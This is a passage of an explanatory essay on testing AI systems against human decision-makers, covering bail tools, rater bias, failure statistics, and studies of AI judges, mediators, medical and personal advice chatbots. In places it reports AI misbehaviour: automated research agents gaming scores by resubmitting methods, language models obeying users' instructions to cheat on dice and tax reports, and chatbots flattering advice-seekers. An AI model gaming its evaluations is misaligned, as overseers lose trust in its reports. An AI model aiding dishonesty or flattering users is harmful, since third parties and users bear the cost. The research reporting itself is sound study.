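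Whether the tool or the judge is better also depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a mistaken release. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the two under different assumptions, with needless bail counted as anywhere from 0.01 to 100 times as bad as a mistaken release. The judges did better than the tool alone if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. The judges therefore did better even if needless bail is considered only half as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive, and the tool alone was not clearly better anywhere in the range.

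A tester can apply the unanimity rule directly to results in this form. If one admissible model of values gives missed court dates a weight of 2 and another gives them a weight of 5, the judges do better under both. If a third model gives them a weight of 1, the rule gives no verdict.

One limitation of the method is that it counts bail as correct whenever the person would have misbehaved if released without it, even if bail would not have prevented the misbehavior. For example, requiring bail from someone who would miss court either way counts as a correct decision.

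### Which humans, and how many

The bail studies used the judges who did the job as their human comparison. People who test language models usually have to recruit humans to compare them with, and many don't. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed papers that introduce tests for language models and found that 146 gave a human result and 305 did not.

Having a human result is not enough if it comes from a few people who may not be good at the task. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes a test in which models recommend maintenance for industrial equipment. Nine people and 29 models answered the same 40 questions. The people averaged 45%, with scores from 25% to 67.5%, and they did not need a certificate in diagnosing such faults. Whether the models "beat humans" depends on which human one means and how much evidence one wants:

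| Standard | Models that met it, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Scored at least as well as the worst person | 29 |
| Scored above the best person | 7 |
| Scored significantly above the average person | 6 |
| Scored significantly above the best person | 0 |

A developer could accurately quote the top row, and a critic the bottom one. But the bottom row is weak evidence that the best person was better than the models. With only 40 questions, a score of 67.5% is compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 52% to 80%. Luck also tends to raise the best score in a group. Even if all nine people had been equally good, the highest score would have averaged about 57%.

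Medical studies vary even more in how many people they compare a model with. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of cancer research, found that studies compared each model with 12 clinicians on average, but the number ranged from one to 109. If a study uses only one clinician, the model may do better only because that clinician is unusually bad at the task.

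Whom to recruit depends on which human decision-makers the system is being compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. That sample would suit a test of whether a system has ordinary human abilities. It would be wrong for a regional government that wants to replace the officials who place people in care homes, because most adults have never made such a placement.

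Even the rule of equal conditions needs care. An official at work can telephone a home and ask about a bed, but the program has no telephone. Banning calls during the test would mean comparing the program with an official who can't work as usual. If calls are allowed, the two no longer do the same task, but the result is closer to what applicants would experience.

Readers can judge such choices only if developers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. Under the standard, a developer with no human comparison should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*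 (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against the whole standard. All three reports included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

### Who marks the answers

The maintenance questions had an answer key. Advice on a moral problem has none, so researchers usually ask people which advice they prefer.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers to 20 readers' dilemmas with those the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had published in The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column. All the dilemmas appeared after the model's release, so it could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. The researchers showed it one of his replies as an example of his style. The raters, who did not know who had written each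 answer, were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy.

Some raters saw one answer to each dilemma and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. The scores for GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly, but this alone doesn't prove that the two were equally useful. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's lead ran from −0.26 to 0.48 points. If a margin set in advance had let GPT-4 trail by up to 0.3 points and still count as no worse than Appiah, it would have met that standard. With a margin of 0.2 points, the result would have been inconclusive.

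Other raters saw both answers and chose the one they found more useful, picking GPT-4's 57% of the time. The public picked it in 59.6% of choices, the experts in 55.5% and the business students in 51.3%, though only the public's preference was statistically significant. Earlier research that Meincke and colleagues cite also found that people rated advice from a newer model, GPT-4o, above Appiah's.

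Knowing who wrote the advice also affects raters' preferences. In a further experiment with 642 people, 72.6% preferred a human adviser when they had not seen any advice. Among people who read both answers, 53.2% preferred the human's when the authors were named, and 46.3% did when they were not. The texts were the same, so a tester could change which adviser won by choosing whether to name them.

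Even with the names hidden, a rater's preference doesn't measure the quality of the advice. The rater reads a few paragraphs about somebody else's problem and never learns what happened when the person followed the advice. The rater may also be responding to the style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues in section 3, attributes that experiment's high ratings to style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by matching GPT-4's style to Appiah's, but one example cannot remove every difference in tone or confidence.

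Language models raise a further difficulty because their developers train them partly on people's approval. Suppose a rating adds a score for how sound the advice is to a score for how agreeable it is to read. An adviser who scores 6 for soundness and 2 for agreeableness gets 8, while another with 5 and 4 gets 9 despite giving less sound advice. Training on ratings rewards both qualities equally, so if it is easier to make an answer more agreeable than to make it sounder, agreeableness will improve more. A newspaper columnist also has to please readers, but has not had thousands of answers adjusted to suit them. A test that also uses ratings then counts this inflated agreeableness in the model's favor, and ratings alone can't show how large the bias is.

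Raters also disagree with each other. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 online workers assess 900 answers from AI assistants, with about five workers per answer. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The language model o3's agreement with the workers' average was 0.58. o3 therefore predicts the average rating well, but the average may still be wrong, and *HumanAgencyBench* does not treat the workers' opinions as the truth.

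The choice of measure matters even for predicting opinions. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good actions as better than people did and bad actions as worse. Correlation misses this kind of error because it mainly measures whether the ratings rise and fall together. A model could rank every situation correctly and still recommend far harsher punishments than people want.

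Measuring the quality of advice requires evidence besides approval. The region could ask applicants again after six months in a home, when they know what the adviser left out. It could also give the program and the officials cases with a known problem, such as a home that is about to close, and count how often each mentions it.

### Failures too rare to see

Counting works well for failures that happen often. For rare ones, a tester may see none at all and still have learned little. If a program fails with probability r in each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, this chance has to be at most 0.05:

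n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

The approximation works for small r because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − r) is about −r. If officials make a disastrous placement once in 10,000 cases, a program needs about 30,000 placements without a disaster to show that it is no worse. If one disaster occurs, the program needs about 47,000 placements.

Comparing a system with people can require a great deal of data. American drivers, for example, cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a driverless car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as they are. Showing that it is safer would take longer. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, it would need nearly 7 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of showing this at the usual 5% significance level, and if the rate were 5% lower, it would need more than 100 billion. In the RAND report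 *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock likewise estimated that hundreds of millions of miles would be needed, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They calculated that the fleets of the time would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, and concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered about 220 million miles by March 2026. The company reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 94% reduction. That implies about three such crashes for Waymo and about 50 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But even 220 million miles without a death would be too few to show that Waymo's death rate is below the human one.

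Data from a single city can also be enough to compare common harms but too limited to compare rare ones. In Atlanta, where Waymo has driven 5.4 million miles, it reports significantly fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over that distance, so cars that were only as safe as human drivers would still have a 30% chance of having none.

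The 3/r rule doesn't account for what a tester knew before the trials. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, and that the miles only add to those reasons. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car never has a certain kind of failure, and think that otherwise the failure occurs at rate r. After 1/r miles without one, a third of the distance the rule requires, they can be 96% sure. Someone who started at 50% would be only 73% sure after the same driving, so the disagreement is about the earlier evidence. The engineers who make this objection still think strong claims of safety are hard to prove.

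A care-home program can be tested faster than a self-driving car, because it can process 30,000 invented applicants in a short time. This helps only if the invented cases resemble real ones and somebody can recognise a disastrous placement on paper. The officials' failure rate may be harder to find than that of human drivers, because police and hospitals record road deaths but nobody may have counted how often officials send people to the wrong home.

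### Where measurement stops

A region could compare its officials with and without a program by running a trial like the one in Wisconsin. It would show the official the program's recommendation in a random half of cases, then record how long people waited and how many moved out of their home within a year. The trial would not require a theory of what applicants truly value. However, the region could not learn from it how society would develop over decades with or without such programs, because there is no second society to compare.

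Suppose that, for every 100 applicants, the program saves 2,000 days of waiting but leads to four more people moving out within a year. The trial can measure both numbers, which work out to 500 days saved for each extra move. The program passes if a move is less bad than 500 days of waiting under every admissible model of values, and the officials do better without it if a move is worse under every model. If the answer differs between models, a larger trial will make the figure of 500 more precise, but it won't show whether the applicants consider a move worse than that much waiting.

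## What have direct comparisons with people found?

Researchers have compared AI systems with judges, scientists, mediators, hired agents and people who decide for themselves. Most of these systems aren't value learners in the strict sense, because they didn't have to infer what anybody wanted. The clearest exceptions are two systems from Google DeepMind, one that divided money and one that mediated discussions. The rest are mostly language models doing some other job, such as applying the law or diagnosing an illness. Their results are still relevant to value learners because they show what can happen when an AI system takes over a person's work or advises someone who used to decide alone.

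### Votes and group statements

Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, put a learned rule to a vote against rules that people had designed. Groups of four played an investment game online. Each player received coins, often with one player getting many more than the others, and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

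The human-designed rules came from three traditions in political philosophy. To see how they differ, suppose there are only two players. One has 10 coins and contributes 5, and the other has 2 and contributes both. The pot grows from 7 coins to 11.2.

| Rule for dividing the pot | Richer player gets | Poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| In proportion to the coins each put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
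| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins each put in | 3.7 | 7.5 |

Koster and colleagues trained their system on simulated players that imitated real ones, adjusting its rule to win as many votes as possible. New groups of people then played under the learned rule and one of three human-designed rules, and voted for the one they preferred. The learned rule won a majority against all three. It offset much of the inequality in starting coins and gave very little to players who kept most of their coins.

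This system is a value learner, since it worked out from people's behaviour which rule they would want and then applied it. But a majority vote is a limited measure, because a rule that took coins from one player and gave them to the other three could win by three votes to one. Koster and colleagues warn of this danger.

In a follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues applied the approach to a resource that runs out unless people give some of it back. The learned rule produced a larger and more equal surplus than the simpler rules they tried. After studying how it worked, they wrote a similar rule that they could explain, and players preferred it to the learned one. Perhaps people prefer a rule they can understand, and measuring only their earnings would not reveal such a preference.

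In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator that also learned what people wanted. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted statements that the group might agree on, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A voting procedure combined the predicted rankings to choose a draft, and the system revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the system's statements as clearer and less biased. The human mediators were laypeople, so this result doesn't show how the system would compare with an experienced professional.

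### Judges and precedent

Comparing an AI system with judges is harder, because people disagree about what a good judge does. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave a simulated appeal to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Other researchers had given the same appeal to 31 US federal judges. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

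The case had four versions. The defendant seemed either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. If only the law matters, the ruling should depend on the precedent and not on the defendant's character.

Sympathy for the defendant influenced the federal judges, and precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o did roughly the opposite, and law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried rewording their instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, with little success. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, with only about eight per version, so the experiment gives a rough idea at best of how strongly sympathy affects judges in general.

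University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a second experiment, which Posner described in a lecture in April 2026. AI models and human judges decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. However, the researchers counted every departure from the law as an error. Some legal tests deliberately leave room for discretion, and a judge who departs from the expected answer under such a test may only be using that discretion.

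The models were better judges on the view that a judge should apply the law as written. On the view that a judge should also consider whether the result is fair to the people involved, a model that ignores those people does worse. If both views are admissible, the unanimity rule doesn't settle which judged better. Posner clearly doubts that following the law closely is enough, and asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

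The experiment also shows how a value learner could go wrong by relying on one kind of evidence. Posner points out that language models learn from published opinions, in which judges give formal legal reasons for their decisions. A system that read only these opinions might conclude that judges care about precedent and little else. If it had watched the 31 judges decide the war crimes appeal, it would have concluded that sympathy mattered more than precedent. Neither source shows which of these influences the judges would endorse if someone pointed them out.

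### Ideas for making models safer

Section 3 described proposals to hand AI safety research to AI systems once they are at least as good at it as people. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave AI agents and experienced researchers the same task. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes.

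Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the result before trying again. Each method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

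The comparison used 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop them. All the researchers had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. In another test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

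The agents had two large advantages. They could see how a method performed and improve it, while the researchers submitted ideas they could not revise. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per fault, so luck probably inflated it more than the researchers' result. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison of ability.

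The unequal comparison might still help a laboratory decide how to spend its money. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so the laboratory could afford many more attempts by agents. But to learn whether the agents have better ideas, it would have to give people the same chance to revise theirs.

Chen and colleagues also compared AI with a human-run procedure. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the best version it produced scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The scores are close, but Claude Sonnet 5 had an advantage because it was working directly to raise the score on this audit.

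People had already decided what counted as good behaviour when they chose the tests, and the agents only had to find ways to score well, so they are not value learners. Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of these 39 attempts became a reported result. There is no matching figure for the human researchers, who could not see any scores.

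### Agents told to cheat

An AI system can harm others by doing exactly what one person wants. Human agents sometimes refuse to do this. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models refuse.

The experiments used a simple game in which people saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results. A reported 1 earned one cent, a 2 earned two cents, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which earned 35 cents if reported honestly. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for a person or a machine to report for them. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned money for following their instructions. The machine agents were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

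People and models almost always obeyed instructions to report honestly. About half of the human agents refused instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of these instructions, and the other three models obeyed 98%. The difference between people and models remained when each received instructions written for the other.

Köbis and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second game, in which people declared income and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully. The models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the dice game. General reminders about honesty reduced cheating somewhat, but an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced it most. All four models are now old, and newer ones may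 comply with such instructions more or less often.

The models did better than people if judged by whether they did what their employer asked, but worse if judged by whether the Red Cross got its money. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 taxpayers ask an agent to hide all their income. If human agents obey a third of the time and models 60% of the time, switching to models raises the number of false returns from about 17 to 30, even though taxpayers are no less honest. A value learner that considered only its user's wishes would have the same fault. If a region replaced its care-home officials with such a program, the program might grant pushy families favours that the officials would have refused.

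Köbis and colleagues also found that people's instructions can be a poor guide to how they would behave themselves. In their first experiment, 95% of people who reported their own dice rolls did so honestly. Others set a dial for a machine, anywhere from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. Among people who chose example data to train the machine, about half chose honest examples. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the differences came from the way people gave their instructions.

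A learner that watched people report their own rolls would therefore infer that they care a great deal about honesty, but if it watched them set the dial, it would infer that they care more about money. This is a practical problem for any system that learns values from instructions, because people may ask a machine to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves.

### Medical decisions with and without a chatbot

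An adviser leaves the final decision to the person, so a test has to compare what people choose with its help to what they would have chosen without it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read about symptoms and imagined having them at home. They then chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant.

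Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group was not given a chatbot but could use whatever they normally used at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as that of the National Health Service.

Bean and colleagues also gave the written cases directly to the models.

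| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right response, and both tended to underestimate how urgent the symptoms were.

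The usual tests of medical chatbots did not predict these results. In several instances, a model answered more than 80% of exam questions about a condition correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching case right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on particular cases were unrelated to real people's scores.

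The participants were not ill, and someone in pain might describe the symptoms better or worse. The models are also out of date. But a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the poor results in naming conditions, because the models almost always named a relevant one when given the whole case. To improve those results, a newer model would have to be better at getting information from people and explaining its conclusions to them.

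### Why a good adviser may not improve choices

When people described the cases in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, down from about 95% when the models worked alone. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people left out important information in their first message, and nine of them never added any more symptoms, which a doctor would have asked about.

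Even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, roughly half of people failed to include one in their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of these, 34% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in people's answers, so people chose from the suggestions little better than at random. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

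*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and the tidy case that a test gives a model. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases. The way symptoms are described can also affect a chatbot's advice. In an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, the chatbot gave less urgent advice in borderline cases when the account included relatives or friends playing down the symptoms.

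Users who know more about the subject may benefit more from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 medical students who used a model reached the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for 34 students without one. Medical students probably know which details to mention and may recognise a plausible diagnosis. The cases also left more room for a model to help. None of the students without a model correctly diagnosed the first case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, whereas Bean and colleagues used common conditions that people could often find with a search engine.

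A program that usually gives good advice can still make its users' choices worse if they accept its bad advice more readily than its good advice. Suppose 60 of every 100 care-home applicants would choose a suitable home by themselves, and a program gives good advice 80% of the time, whether or not the applicant would have chosen well alone. It will give good advice to 32 of the 40 who would have chosen badly, and bad advice to 12 of the 60 who would have chosen well.

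| How applicants respond | Choices improved | Choices made worse | Suitable choices per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Everyone follows the advice | 32 | 12 | 80 |
| They follow half of all advice | 16 | 6 | 70 |
| They follow a quarter of the good advice and three-quarters of the bad | 8 | 9 | 59 |

The last row is plausible because good advice is sometimes unwelcome. For example, people may be happier to hear that they needn't move yet than that they can no longer manage the stairs at home. A developer who tested only the program would report 80% accuracy in every row. Finding out which row applies requires testing the program with real applicants.

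### Following advice on personal problems

Unlike medical cases, career and marriage problems usually don't have answers that experts can agree on in advance, so researchers often measure how people feel after getting advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, participants reported whether they had followed any advice and answered questions about their well-being.

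About 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People were no less likely to follow advice with serious consequences. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the model's advice.

People who received the advice did not feel better than the control group. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the control group on a combined scale of well-being. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. A benefit of more than about 0.04 points is therefore unlikely, though the advice would meet a standard that allowed scores up to 0.1 points below the control group's.

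People who followed the advice felt better at the follow-up than those who ignored it. The same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies, so the difference does not show that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later.

The control group also spent 20 minutes with a chatbot, so neither group made unaided choices. Discussing a problem was no better for well-being than discussing a hobby, but the trial could not show whether either was better or worse than no conversation at all. Luettgau and colleagues also ran a filter that removed potentially harmful replies. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

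Some participants talked to a version of GPT-4o that had information about them, including their answers to questions about their problem. This version was closer to a value learner than the standard one because it could fit its advice to what they had said about themselves. Participants followed its advice 77.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the standard version, and their well-being was 0.05 points higher at the follow-up. But they did no better than the people who had talked about hobbies.

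A 20-minute conversation may be too short to show much. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a 2025 study, people talked to an AI system repeatedly for a month. Those who discussed emotional issues had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but a single conversation had no such effect.

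People also care about things other than well-being. Someone who takes advice to look after a sick brother may be more tired and anxious three weeks later and still be glad they took it. A tester could ask people whether they are glad they took the advice, but their answer may depend on the adviser in another way.

### Advice that changes its judge

People usually judge the advice they receive after it may have changed what they want. A program can therefore do well either by helping people get what they already wanted or by changing their preferences to match its recommendations. This makes it hard to compare a program's advice with the choices people make unaided.

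The widow from section 2 would choose Elm House, near her daughter, if she decided alone. In this example, she at first accepts only the family model as an interpretation of her values. An advice program then talks at length about the kitchens and the freedom at Ash House, and by the end she accepts only the independence model and moves there. The scores are the same as in section 2.

| | Elm House (unaided choice) | Ash House (with advice) | Verdict on the advice |
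|---|---|---|---|
| Values before the advice | 7 | 3 | Worse |
| Values after the advice | 5 | 8 | Better |

If the region asks her six months later, she will say that the program helped, and it might have. She may have realised during the conversation how much she missed cooking, in which case her later values are better informed than her earlier ones. Or the program may have worn her down because Ash House had empty rooms. The scores would be the same in both cases, so they cannot show which happened.

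Some evidence suggests that talking to chatbots changes how people think about advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. Some versions of the model had personal information about the user and others did not. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, more than this information did. Asking an AI system for advice could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other people. Everyone in the trial talked to a model, though, so there was no comparison group of people who didn't.

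Flattery is an obvious way to win over the person judging the advice. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes research by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that chatbots tend to agree with people seeking personal advice, even those who describe harmful or illegal behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues cite further experiments in which such advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. Someone told by a chatbot that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault may rate the advice highly for that reason. A model could also influence users unintentionally by passing on a bias of its own, such as the exaggerated preference for inaction that researchers have found in some language models.

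A tester could judge advice only by the values people had beforehand. A program would then gain nothing by changing those values, but the test would also count it as a failure when someone learns something important. The tester would have to score the film subscriber who discovers a love of documentaries as though she still cared only about thrillers.

Another option is to require an improvement under both sets of values, which extends the unanimity rule over time. Ash House would get no verdict, because the two sets disagree. Oak House would pass, because it beats Elm House by 8 to 7 on the family model and by 7 to 5 on the independence model. This cautious standard would often give no verdict on the conversations that changed people most, for better or worse.

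A third way is to run a randomised trial, in which the region could give the program to half of its applicants and ask everyone about their values six months later. Because the two groups start out alike on average, the answers of those without the program show roughly what the others would have wanted if they had never used it. The region could use these answers to score the homes that the advised group chose. This accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as a growing need for company. But the method works only for averages, and it still gives the program no credit for anything it taught people about themselves.

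The region could also test directly for steering by writing two versions of the program with the same facts, one beginning with family and Elm House and the other with independence and Ash House. Each version would go to a random half of a group of volunteers considering an invented case. If most people in each group preferred the home their version began with, their satisfaction would be weak evidence that either version led people to the right home. If most people chose the same home whichever version they used, the region could place more trust in their judgment.

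Bean and colleagues avoided the problem because doctors settled the answers before anyone saw a chatbot, but Tessler and colleagues' test of a mediator did not. People's views often moved closer together during the discussion, so some of the agreement at the end may have come from that shift rather than from a statement that captured what they had thought all along. Such a shift may be a success for a mediator, but if a program is supposed to help a widow find the home she wants, whether the shift is a success depends on how it came about.

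### Results by measure

The same system could do better than people on one measure and worse on another, so the table gives each measure its own row.

| Study | Compared with | Measure | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koster and colleagues | Three human-designed rules | Players' votes | Better |
| Tessler and colleagues | Lay mediators | Preference for the group statement | Better |
| Posner and Saran | Federal judges | Following precedent | Better |
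| Posner and Saran | Federal judges | Responding to the defendant's circumstances | Less responsive; better or worse depending on one's view of judging |
| University of Chicago Law School | Human judges | Applying choice-of-law rules without error | Better |
| Chen and colleagues | Researchers' ideas, without revision | Reducing faults in small models | Better |
| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic's own safety training | Score on a behaviour audit | Slightly worse |
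| Köbis and colleagues | Human agents | Obeying honest instructions | About equal |
| Köbis and colleagues | Human agents | Refusing to cheat | Worse |
| Bean and colleagues | People using their usual sources | Naming a relevant condition | Worse |
| Bean and colleagues | People using their usual sources | Choosing the right response | No significant difference |
| Rheumatology trial | Medical students without a model | Correct diagnosis | Better |
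| Luettgau and colleagues | A chatbot conversation about hobbies | Well-being straight afterwards | Worse |
| Luettgau and colleagues | A chatbot conversation about hobbies | Well-being two to three weeks later | About equal |

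## Can the course the world is already on serve as the baseline?

Most of the studies in section 6 compared AI systems with people over minutes or weeks. If a region uses a care-home program for ten years, much else will change, so the region may want to compare the results with how things would otherwise have gone. People often call this baseline "the status quo", but the phrase can mean today's state held fixed, the future without this learner, or the future in which someone else deploys a worse one.

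Suppose applicants now wait 160 days for a bed, and would wait 190 days ten years from now if the region used the program. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Baseline | Wait in ten years | Verdict on the program |
|---|---|---|
| Today's wait held fixed | 160 days | 30 days worse |
| No program, and an ageing population | 220 days | 30 days better |
| A worse program from another supplier | 260 days | 70 days better |

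The region can't choose to keep waits at 160 days, because the population will age whatever the region does. Today's state is therefore often an ideal standard, though it doesn't look like one. The other two baselines are real alternatives, but the region has to predict them, since nobody can observe a future that didn't happen (section 5 described the same gap in bail records).

### Relative to what?

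Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, worries that AI will speed up technology more than the philosophical understanding people need to use it well. He expects readers to ask what baseline he is using, and answers that an aligned AI could push progress in a bad direction compared with a world without AI and still be an improvement on a world with only unaligned AI.

Dai imagines a world that has not yet invented nuclear weapons. Someone builds an AI that is aligned with its user, very good at developing nuclear weapons, and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody had such weapons. But if several nations have the AI, weapons technology will advance much faster than everything else, even though each copy does what its user wants.

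An example with invented scores shows how a test can miss this. Two rival nations score 10 each if neither has the AI. If only one has it, that nation scores 12 and the other 2. If both have it, they score 5 each. A nation's own copy of the AI raises its score from 10 to 12 if its rival has no copy, and from 2 to 5 if its rival has one, so each copy passes when a tester compares the world with and without that copy. But the two copies together lower both nations' scores from 10 to 5, which the tester will discover only by comparing the world with both copies to the world with neither.

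Dai suggests building an AI that is especially good at making agreements with other AIs, so that the AIs could rule out the weapons in advance. He isn't sure the agreements would hold, because users might be able to override them. He thinks people may have to stop developing AI if nothing else works.

An AI is more likely to pass if it is compared with a worse one, so developers have an incentive to choose this baseline. Suppose a world without AI scores 100, a world with the developer's AI scores 80 and a world with a rival's AI scores 40. If the rival would deploy its AI with probability p, the expected score if the developer holds back is 100 − 60p, so deploying is better only if p is more than one-third. Even then, the developer must show that deploying first would stop the rival, because otherwise the world may end up with both systems. Two developers could also each use the other as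 an excuse to deploy, even if neither would have done so alone.

### Side effects

Researchers who study side effects have defined some of these baselines precisely enough to program them. A side effect is a change that an agent causes but its task doesn't require, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Designers can't list every such change, so they can subtract a general penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

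reward for the task − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state departs from the baseline, and β sets how heavily this counts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

- the starting state, which is the world as it was when the agent began;
- inaction, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything;
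- stepwise inaction, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything the same except for its last action, and had done nothing instead.

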